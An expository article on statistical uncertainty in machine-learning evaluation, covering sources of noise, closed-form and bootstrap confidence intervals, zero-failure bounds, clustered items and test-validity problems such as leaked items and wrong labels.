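# Confidence intervals and significance tests for comparing machine-learning models

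## What a test score estimates and why it varies

Researchers compare machine-learning models by running them on the same test questions and counting the correct answers. The resulting score is an estimate, and it would differ somewhat if the researchers used other questions, had the model answer again, or retrained it with the same recipe. The standard tools for handling this variation are confidence intervals, which put a margin around a score, and significance tests, which help an analyst judge whether a gap between two scores is larger than chance alone would often produce.

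Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 500 items, where an item is one question, task or example in a test set. The results fall into four groups:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 385 | 35 |
| A wrong | 20 | 60 |

On a test of 500 items, A answers 420 correctly (84%) and B answers 405 (81%). They are both right or both wrong on 445 items, so the three-point gap comes entirely from the other 55. Whether this makes A better depends on what the 500 items represent, and on whether "A" means the recorded answers, the model that produced them, or the procedure used to train such models.

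### From a sample to an interval

Statisticians call the 500 items a sample, and they call everything the items could have been drawn from the population. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, defines the population as the set of all possible data points and assumes the sample is drawn from it at random. Nobody has such a set for tests of language models, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions come from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This assumption lets us treat the 84% score on 500 items as an estimate of the skill that the test's makers set out to measure.

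The likely error of that estimate depends on the variance, the average squared distance of individual results from their mean. When each item scores 1 or 0, a model that succeeds 84% of the time has a per-item variance of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.134. The variance of an average over independent items is the per-item variance divided by the number of items, which for A is 0.134/500. The square root of that, about 0.016, is the standard error, the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated measurements. If someone tested A on many new sets of 500 items, the scores would typically differ from A's true rate by about 1.6 percentage points, or eight items.

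A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Miller's version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which gives A a range of 80.8% to 87.2%. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals built this way will contain the true value, provided that the formula's assumptions hold. The share that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage, which can be well below 95% for a nominal 95% interval.

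A 95% confidence interval of 80.8% to 87.2% does not mean that A's true rate has a 95% chance of lying in that range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes this reading in a list of 25 common misinterpretations. The true rate is fixed, so a finished interval either contains it or does not. Jerzy Neyman, who devised the method, corrected a questioner on the same point by saying that the true mean is "an unknown constant" and not a random variable, in an exchange reprinted in the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?*. To give the true rate a probability, an analyst needs a further assumption about how good A was likely to be before the test. It is also wrong to expect 95% of repeat scores to fall inside the interval. Greenland and colleagues put the figure at 83% for two independent studies of equal precision,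 because the second estimate has its own error.

### Three claims and the noise behind each

Someone who sees 84% against 81% may want to conclude any of the following:

- A did better on these 500 items.
- The trained model A is better on items of this kind. A trained model is one fixed set of weights, the product of one training run.
- The training method that produced A is better. A training method is the whole recipe of data, architecture and settings, and it yields a different trained model each time someone runs it.

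It is easy to move from a claim about a trained model to a claim about the method that produced it without noticing. Dietterich illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells wants the best classifier, because that classifier goes into the instrument. A company whose e-mail program learns to filter junk from each user's messages wants the best learning algorithm, because the program will train new filters after the sale. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for language models, between a single "artifact" and the "procedure" that created it. Researchers who propose a new training technique are making a claim about the procedure, even if they have trained only one artifact with it.

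Item noise is the variation in a score that comes from using one set of items rather than another equally good one. It affects even a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Item noise alone would change each count by about five from one set of questions to the next, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

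Answer noise arises because the same model can answer the same item differently. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, and an answer seed is the number that fixes those random picks. Miller splits the variance of a score accordingly. Write x for the model's average result on an item, over all the answers it might give, and σ² for the variance of single answers around that average. With n items,

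Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) is the item part and E[σ²], the mean of σ² over items, is the answer part. If the chance of success is spread evenly over items from 0 to 1, the item part is 1/12 and the answer part 1/6. Two thirds of the variance then comes from the luck of the answers, and averaging many answers per item removes it. The rest yields only to more items.

A's standard error of 1.6 points already includes both parts, because it is calculated from one recorded answer per item. The counts alone are not enough to determine how much each part contributes. If A always succeeds on 420 items and always fails on the other 80, a second run would score exactly 84% again. If it instead has an 84% chance of success on every item, the number of correct answers in a second run would typically differ from the expected 420 by about eight. Distinguishing these cases requires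 running A on the same items more than once.

Training noise is the variation that arises because repeated runs of one training method produce different models. Dietterich traces it to the selection of training data, where adding or deleting a few examples can change the classifier a great deal, and to randomness inside the algorithm, such as a neural network's random initial weights. A training seed fixes the random choices of a run. As Wang points out, it behaves differently from an answer seed. Answer seeds affect each item separately, so good and bad luck largely cancel over 500 items. A training seed changes the model that answers every item, so one lucky run can raise the chance of success on hundreds of items together, and a longer test will not average out this effect.

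Which noise counts depends on the claim:

| Claim | Item noise | Answer noise | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scored higher on these 500 items in this run | no | no | no |
| A would score higher on these 500 items on average over repeated runs | no | yes | no |
| Trained model A is better on items of this kind | yes | yes | no |
| The method that produced A is better on items of this kind | yes | yes | yes |

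The claim in the top row is only that 420 is more than 405. It has its own row because people often treat "did better on these items", which describes one run, as a prediction about the next run. For a method, the variance formula has an additional term for training, which one training run per method is not enough to estimate.

Published intervals often account for one source of noise and omit another. *CodeLift* (2026), which compares ways of training coding models, used one training run per method in its main comparison and computed intervals by resampling the test issues with the trained models fixed. These intervals apply only to those trained models and omit variation between training runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) computes its intervals from four training seeds and states that none of them covers uncertainty from the 31 test photographs.

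Ignoring variation between training seeds can change whether a difference appears significant. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that one variant of a detector gave fewer false positives on clean slides than another. The difference was about 0.02, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.046, so it looked significant when only the test set could vary. The paper still lists it among the results that do not hold up. As a heuristic, it suggests discounting any difference smaller than roughly twice the standard deviation between training seeds, even if the interval over test data excludes zero.

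### When the benchmark is the whole target

Some statisticians would leave item noise out of many comparisons. They argue that a benchmark is a fixed list and that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items, so variation in their difficulty is a property of the test, not a source of error. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every run scores 50%, but an interval that treats the problems as random draws would still have a substantial width.

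The correct width of a confidence interval depends on which target the score estimates. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 language models attempt 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each prompt, and then pooled the 495 results per model as if all were independent. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for accuracy on new problems, because repeated attempts at one problem provide less information about new problems than attempts at different ones. The same interval was about twice as wide as it should be for accuracy on the 99 problems themselves, because it included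 lasting differences in difficulty between problems as if they were random variation between runs. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Wang considers the fixed list of questions the right target in only a few cases: a driving-knowledge exam with published questions, where learning those questions is the point, or a specific open problem such as P versus NP (whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check), where people care about that one problem. On most tests, Wang holds, people care about the ability behind the score, so the interval should include item noise. Ye accepts the fixed list in more cases, including any report on a published benchmark and any comparison of two models on the same problems, but grants that broad scientific questions usually concern a population of tasks.

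A reasonable argument for Ye's position is that benchmark items are seldom a random sample of anything. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems from one website, and they concede that treating them as draws from a population is an idealisation. An unrepresentative choice of items adds doubt about performance on new tasks, but it is still true that 500 other items might have given a different result. Whether to account for this item noise depends on how the score is used. Someone reporting that model A leads on this benchmark can leave it out, but someone deciding whether to use A for work that is not on the benchmark has to include it.

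Even when the list of test items is fixed, evaluators introduce item noise if they run only part of it. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the error from observing only a subset of a finite set and the error from the set itself being a sample of something larger. Running every item removes the first error but not the second.

### What no interval covers

More items, more answers and more training runs reduce the three kinds of noise. They do not correct a fault in the test itself, and the confidence interval around a faulty score can look normal.

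Leaked items are one such fault. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the reference solution or exact problem details for some tasks, which is evidence that the models had seen them in training. The grading was also unsound. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole test. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The usual formula gives that score a standard error of under two points, whether or not the 82 flawed problems are in the set. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports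 that NIST now runs an evaluation programme on data that developers cannot see, to prevent such leaks.

Wrong labels are harder to notice, because few people recheck them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) observes that benchmark labels are effectively frozen at release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. In the example with A and B, only A got 35 of the items right and only B got 20. If the answer key were wrong on 8 of those 35 items and B's answers to them were correct, the counts would become 27 and 28, and B would lead.

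A test can also measure something other than its name suggests. *Construct validity* is how well a test captures the concept it is supposed to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a high score may be "irrelevant or even misleading" when construct validity is low. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on the other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Using ten times as many BBQ items would make the confidence interval much narrower, but the score might still measure reasoning rather than bias.

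## Closed-form intervals for one trained model

A closed-form interval is calculated from the recorded item scores with a formula, without resampling them. The range of 80.8% to 87.2% for A is a normal interval, the most familiar kind. It suits a test of 500 items on which the model makes 80 mistakes. On a test of 20 items, it can extend above 100% or have zero width, and it is usually too narrow when the items come in related groups. Statisticians have other formulas for these cases, but none of them accounts for training noise.

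### The normal interval

Let s₁ to sₙ be a model's scores on n items drawn independently from a population in which the scores have mean μ and variance σ². The analyst wants to know μ but observes only the sample average, s̄. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so s̄ has variance σ²/n and standard error σ/√n.

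The central limit theorem adds the shape of the error. As n grows, the distribution of (s̄ − μ)/(σ/√n) approaches a standard normal curve, whatever the individual scores look like, as long as their variance is finite. A standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with a probability of 95%. Rearranging that statement to isolate μ gives

s̄ − 1.96 σ/√n ≤ μ ≤ s̄ + 1.96 σ/√n,

which holds in about 95% of repetitions when n is large. Nobody knows σ, so the analyst replaces it with the standard deviation of the observed scores, the square root of Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n − 1). With few items this estimate is itself shaky, and analysts often replace 1.96 with a larger factor from Student's t distribution, such as 2.045 for 30 items. That correction is exact only if the scores themselves follow a normal curve.

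When answers are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, squaring a score doesn't change it, so the variance simplifies to s̄(1 − s̄) and the standard error to √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). For A, this gives the standard error of 1.6 points found earlier and an interval of 84% ± 3.2 points. Statisticians call this version the Wald interval.

The shortcut is wrong for tests that give partial credit. The variance of partial-credit scores is at most s̄(1 − s̄), and usually less, because a score between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. If A had earned 0.84 on every item, its scores would have no variance, yet the shortcut would still give a standard error of 1.6 points. Miller found this error in Meta's Llama 3 report, which used the shortcut for fractional scores too and so made some intervals wider than necessary.

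### Short tests and near-perfect scores

Suppose a model answers 19 of 20 items correctly. The formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval of 85.4% to 104.6%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the model answers all 20 correctly, s̄(1 − s̄) is zero and the interval has zero width at 100%, even though 20 items cannot establish that the model never fails.

The upper limit passes 100% whenever the share of wrong answers is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) derives this condition from the formula. On any test of 14 or more items, the limit passes 100% only when the model makes one, two or three mistakes. This still happens on long tests, but the overshoot is tiny. For example, a model with 497 of 500 right gets an upper limit of 100.08%.

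Both faults occur with real results. Bowyer and colleagues computed normal intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use and on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. Some intervals extended beyond the possible range of scores, and others had zero width. Short tests are common because expert-written items are expensive. Even on a long test, there may be few questions behind each result when developers report results by category. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 research-level mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

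### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The normal interval collapses at 20 of 20 because it calculates the standard error from the observed score. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed calculating it from each candidate for the true rate instead. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies close enough to the observed share p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Take 20 of 20 again. If the true rate were 84%, the standard error would be 8.2 points. The observed 100% would then be 16 points away, just inside 1.96 standard errors, so 84% belongs in the interval. At 83% the gap of 17 points is slightly too large. Squaring both sides turns the condition into a quadratic equation in p, and its two roots are the limits:

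[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This interval is centred roughly on the score the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. Its limits always stay within 0 to 100%.

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal curve. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each number of right answers in n independent trials. For 19 right answers out of 20, the lower limit is 75.1%, the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 19 or more right. The upper limit is 99.9%, the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 19 or fewer right.

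The Beta interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the test. The usual prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After x right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow the Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Interval | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
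|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The three alternatives give similar numbers here but have different guarantees. With independent items, Clopper-Pearson has at least 95% coverage for every true rate and every test length, but its intervals are somewhat wider than necessary. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below it for some true rates. The Beta interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior, but its coverage for a single fixed rate can be above or below 95%.

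When a model gets 20 of 20 right, the middle 95% of the curve excludes the 100% it scored. To include that score, an analyst can instead take the most probable 95% of the curve, which runs from 86.7% to 100%.

For ordinary accuracy scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Beta, partly because both kept close to the stated coverage on short tests in their simulations. Common software computes them as easily as the normal interval. For A's 420 correct answers out of 500, all three alternatives agree with the normal interval to within half a percentage point at each end, so the choice makes little difference. It does matter on a test of 20 items, and on longer tests where mistakes are rare.

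### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. Suppose 300 independent trials of a model produce no harmful answer. The normal interval for the failure rate would run from zero to zero. A better limit follows from asking how high the failure rate q could be before a clean result became surprising. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the exact one-sided 95% upper limit, which is also the Clopper-Pearson limit:

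q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation medical statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials without a failure, the rule gives 1% and the exact limit is 0.99%. A model with a 1% failure rate would still pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time. For 20 trials without a failure, the exact limit is 13.9%.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors not to conclude that a risk is zero just because no events have been observed. The same problem arises in engineering, where inspectors monitor many components and most never fail.

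Establishing a low upper limit on a failure rate requires many trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to a detector of machine-written text, where a failure is a false alarm on a document that a person wrote. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one document in a thousand triggers a false alarm, an auditor needs 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms. The paper requires the auditor to fix the number of documents in advance, because stopping when the results look good invalidates the limit. The documents must also be independent, and several by one author, or several from related prompts, may not be. Similarly, a safety test that rewords 30 dangerous requests ten times each has 300 trials but may provide little more information than 30 independent trials.

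The upper limit also does not establish that any failures exist. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson limits for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, and notes that the lower limit stays at zero until a harmful answer appears. This can take an enormous number of samples when harmful answers are rare. After 300 clean trials, the data are consistent with both a harmless model and one that would produce thousands of harmful answers in a million requests.

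### Scores that are not simple averages

Some scores are not averages over items, so the central limit theorem does not apply to them directly. A common one is F1, which researchers use when a model has to find the positive cases in a set, such as the e-mails that are spam. With TP for positives the model finds, FP for false alarms and FN for positives it misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The *delta method* extends the normal interval to such scores. It approximates the curved formula with a straight line near the observed value, which works when the likely errors are small enough that the curve is nearly straight over their range. For a score g that depends on one estimated quantity, the standard error of g is approximately the slope of g times the standard error of that quantity. When g depends on several counts, each count has its own slope.

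Write d for the denominator, 2TP + FP + FN. One more true positive raises F1 by about 2(1 − F1)/d. One more false alarm or missed positive lowers it by about F1/d. A correctly ignored negative changes nothing. These contributions add up to zero over the whole test, so the variance of F1 is approximately the sum of their squares. Bowyer and colleagues derive the same result with matrices, and it simplifies to

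SE(F1) = √(F1 (1 − F1)(2 − F1) / d).

Suppose the 500 items in A's test were yes-or-no cases, with A's 420 right answers split into 120 true positives and 300 true negatives, and its 80 mistakes into 40 false alarms and 40 misses. Then d is 320 and F1 is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.027 and an interval of 0.70 to 0.80. A's accuracy on the same answers has a standard error of 0.016. F1 is less certain because it ignores the 300 true negatives and is therefore based on fewer items.

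The delta method has the same faults as the normal interval. For example, a model with no false alarms and no misses has an F1 of 1 and a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues instead start from a uniform prior over the shares of the four outcomes, draw a few thousand sets of shares from the updated distribution, compute F1 for each set, and take the middle 95% of the results.

Some scores called F1 don't need the delta method. Some reading-comprehension tests compute F1 for each answer from its word overlap with the reference answer, then average over questions. The final score is therefore an ordinary average of fractional scores.

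### Bounds that hold at any sample size

Clopper-Pearson works only for right-or-wrong scores. For a short test with partial credit, an analyst can get guaranteed coverage from a concentration inequality, which bounds the probability that the average score is far from its true mean. It assumes only that the scores are independent and lie within a known range, such as 0 to 1.

The best known is Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the average misses the true mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

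s̄ ± √(ln 40 / 2n), or about s̄ ± 1.358/√n.

For A, the margin is 6.1 points, nearly twice the normal interval's 3.2. The interval is wider because the bound has to hold for the most variable scores possible, and it does not shrink when the actual scores vary little. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) measured this extra width for models that outline organs and tumours in scans and receive a fractional score for each image. Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as intervals from the t distribution, and about seven times as wide where the scores varied least.

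The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed standard deviation, σ̂. Its 95% margin is

σ̂ √(2 ln 80 / n) + 7 ln 80 / (3(n − 1)).

The second term accounts for estimating the variance from the data, and on short tests it is the larger of the two. In the typical case that André and colleagues studied, the empirical Bernstein interval became narrower than Hoeffding's at about 200 images. Even with unlimited data, it would remain 1.5 times as wide as the t interval. Right-or-wrong scores vary more, so the empirical Bernstein interval needs more items to become narrower than Hoeffding's. For A, its margin is 6.9 points, still wider than Hoeffding's, and a model with A's accuracy would need about 1,400 items before the empirical Bernstein margin was the narrower one.

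Neither bound makes much sense for right-or-wrong scores, because Clopper-Pearson offers the same guarantee with a much narrower interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) bounds the error rate among the answers that a model is confident enough to give. It includes both a Hoeffding and a Clopper-Pearson version, and notes that Clopper-Pearson is often less conservative when few answers qualify. The difference is largest when failures are rare. After 300 trials without a failure, the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1% with Hoeffding and 1% with Clopper-Pearson.

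### Related items

All the intervals above assume that the items are independent, but many tests include groups of related items by design. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage can get most of them wrong. These ten questions form a cluster, and they provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

The variance of the average shows what goes wrong. In full, it is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of item scores, divided by n²:

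Var(s̄) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ).

The covariance of two scores is positive when they tend to be high or low together. If all items are independent, every covariance between different items is zero, and only the n variances remain. This is how the ordinary standard error arises. If only the clusters are independent, the covariances within each cluster remain too. Miller takes a standard solution from the social sciences and estimates each of these with the product of the two scores' distances from the overall average:

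SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster. When one passage's scores are all above or all below average, its products are positive and the standard error grows. When scores within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Suppose A's 500 items were five questions on each of 100 passages, and A got every question right on 84 passages and every question wrong on the other 16. The score would still be 84%, but the clustered standard error would be 3.7 points, the same as for 100 independent items, instead of 1.6. The interval would run from 76.8% to 91.2%.

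Most tests fall between this extreme and full independence. Survey statisticians call the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual formula, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. With five questions per passage, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the variance.

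Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three widely used tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would be equally precise, calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
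|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is much less precise because its clusters are larger and the scores within them are more alike. DROP's clusters average 16 questions, and RACE-H's average three. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow because they ignore clustering.

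Rewriting existing items to make a test longer also creates clusters. For *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 requests that could lead an AI agent to break EU law and had a language model produce nine variations of each, for 600 in total. GPT-4.1 acted legally 49.5% of the time, with an ordinary interval of 45.7% to 53.2% and a clustered one of 40.2% to 58.8%. For six of the seven models, clustering made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide. The maximum with ten versions per request is about 3.2 times, so the 540 variations added very little precision. For the seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper prints the same interval twice. Its width matches the other models' clustered intervals, so the ordinary one is probably missing.

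The clustered formula needs many clusters because it estimates the variation between them from the data. With few clusters, it tends to understate the error, and *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50. The 60 original requests in EU-Agent-Bench just meet this minimum, but its scores for single areas of law are each based on ten requests. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals do not solve this problem, since they assume independent items.

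What counts as a cluster depends on how the items were chosen for the test. *GYROval* draws on work in econometrics that bases clustering on the sampling procedure, because correlation between items is not enough to justify it. If the makers of a reading test chose passages first and then wrote questions about each, the passage is the right cluster, because a new edition of the test would have new passages.

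### Reporting and reducing the error of a single score

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, along with the number of questions and, if questions are related, the number of clusters. A's entry would read 84.0% (1.6%), with 500 questions. Readers can use these figures to compute an interval and judge whether the normal approximation is safe.

An analyst can reduce the part of the error that comes from answer noise by collecting several answers to each item and averaging them within items before computing the standard error. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers immediately, without written reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score, which takes less computation. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 then scores 0.7 every time, so no answer noise remains.

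Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can also reduce answer noise, but Miller advises against it unless the model will be used at that temperature. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so it is always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong on the others. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answering can't reduce that variance. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances are instead spread evenly from one third to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%, although the model is no more capable.

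Many evaluation tools estimate the standard error by bootstrapping, which means resampling the observed scores thousands of times. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average over many items, because the central limit theorem applies. For A, the bootstrap estimate would converge to the same 1.6 points that the formula gives. Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem of short tests either. If a model gets 20 of 20 right, every resample also contains 20 right answers, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too. Miller still sees a use for bootstrapping with complicated sampling schemes and with scores that have no simple formula for their standard error.

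## Bootstrap intervals: how resampling works and when it is needed

The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates a score's uncertainty by resampling the observed data many times and recomputing the score each time. It is useful for scores such as a point on a fitted curve, and for tests whose items are related at several levels, but a plain average such as A's 84% does not need it.

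### The procedure

For a trained model with recorded answers, the steps are:

1. Draw n items at random from the n items in the test, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Compute the score on the drawn items. The result is one replicate.
3. Repeat both steps many times, typically 1,000 to 10,000.
4. Take the standard deviation of the replicates as the standard error, or the range of the middle 95% of them as the interval.

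Resampling does not require running the model again. Each item goes back before the next draw, so some items appear several times in a replicate and others not at all. On a test of 500 items, a replicate omits about 37% of them on average. If the items did not go back, every replicate would contain the same 500 items and have exactly the original score of 84%.

The analyst wants to know how far scores on new samples of items would fall from the true rate, but has only one sample. The bootstrap treats that sample as the population, draws new samples from it with replacement, and measures how far their scores fall from the observed score.

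We can calculate A's bootstrap interval without a computer. Each draw has an 84% chance of picking an item that A answered correctly, so the number of correct answers in a replicate follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 420 and a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.84 × 0.16), or 8.2 items. That is 1.64 percentage points, the same as the standard error from the formula. The middle 95% of replicates have about 404 to 436 correct answers, so the interval is 80.8% to 87.2%, which matches the normal interval.

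The standard deviation of the replicates, 1.64 points, is already the standard error, because each replicate is a score on a whole test. The closed-form calculation divides by √n because it starts from the standard deviation of single item scores (0.37 for A). Dividing the 1.64 points by √500 would mistakenly give an interval of 83.9% to 84.1%, about 22 times too narrow.

More replicates make the estimated standard error more precise, but they do not add data. With 1,000 replicates, the estimate typically differs by about 2% from the value that unlimited replicates would give, and with 10,000 by less than 1%. That value is still 1.64 points, and only a test with more items would lower it.

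Machine-learning researchers also use "bootstrap" for a procedure that resamples the training data, trains a new model on each resample and tests it on the items left out. This procedure evaluates a training method and needs one training run per resample. A bootstrap that keeps the trained model fixed gives an interval that does not include variation from training.

### Four ways to read the interval

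The *percentile* interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the replicates. Its limits are always possible scores, because every replicate is a possible score. But the interval can be too high or too low when the replicates are skewed or when the standard error depends on the true rate.

The *basic* interval assumes that the observed score varies around the true rate as the replicates vary around the observed score. If replicates rarely exceed the observed score by more than some amount, the observed score should rarely exceed the true rate by more than that amount. The lower limit is therefore the observed score minus its distance to the replicates' 97.5th percentile, and the upper limit is the observed score plus its distance to their 2.5th percentile. This corrects for replicates that tend to fall on one side of the observed score, but it can put a limit above 100%.

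The *studentised* interval divides each replicate's distance from the observed score by that replicate's own standard error. The percentiles of these ratios replace −1.96 and 1.96 in the normal formula. This corrects for skew and for error in the estimated standard error. If there is no formula for the score's standard error, the analyst has to run a second bootstrap inside every replicate, so 1,000 replicates with 100 inner replicates each require 100,000 extra computations of the score.

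The *bias-corrected and accelerated* interval, or BCa, changes which percentiles the analyst reads. It uses two numbers. The bias correction, z₀, is the point on the standard normal curve that has the same share of the curve below it as the share of replicates below the observed score, with ties counted as half. The acceleration, a, describes how quickly the standard error changes with the true value, and analysts usually estimate it by leaving out one item at a time. Each limit is the percentile given by

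Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))),

where z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a point on the normal curve into the share below it. If z₀ and a are both zero, BCa matches the percentile interval. For A, both are about −0.014, and the formula gives the 2.1st and 97.0th percentiles.

| Interval | 420 of 500 | 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.8% to 87.2% | 85.4% to 104.6% |
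| Percentile | 80.8% to 87.2% | 85% to 100% |
| Basic | 80.8% to 87.2% | 90% to 105% |
| Studentised | 80.5% to 87.0% | no lower limit |
| BCa | 80.6% to 87.0% | 75% to 100% |
| Wilson | 80.5% to 87.0% | 76.4% to 99.1% |

On 500 items, all the methods give nearly the same interval. The studentised and BCa limits are slightly lower than the others and close to Wilson's, because these three methods allow for the larger standard error that goes with a lower true rate. On 20 items, the percentile interval starts at 85%, well above Wilson's lower limit. The studentised method fails because 36% of the replicates contain no mistake and so have a standard error of zero. BCa comes close to Wilson, but its lower limit is roughly the eighth lowest of 10,000 replicates, so it is sensitive to random variation in the resampling. Wilson's interval is simpler and more stable for right-or-wrong scores on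 a short test.

### What to redraw

The units that an analyst redraws determine what the interval means:

| Redrawn | Kept fixed | The interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| Items, each with all its answers | Nothing else | The model's score on other items of the same kind |
| Passages, each with all its questions | The questions within each passage | The model's score on other passages |
| Answers within each item | The list of items | The model's score in other runs on the same items |

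In the earlier example, A answers five questions on each of 100 passages and gets all five either right or wrong. Resampling single questions gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while resampling whole passages gives 3.7, the same as the clustered formula. The question-level figure is too small because resampling questions hardly varies the selection of passages. A given passage is missing from only about 0.7% of replicates, compared with about 37% when resampling whole passages.

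Redrawing answers within items requires several recorded answers per item. With only one, every replicate would be identical. With k answers per item, the bootstrap captures only (k − 1)/k of the variance from answer noise, which is half when k = 2.

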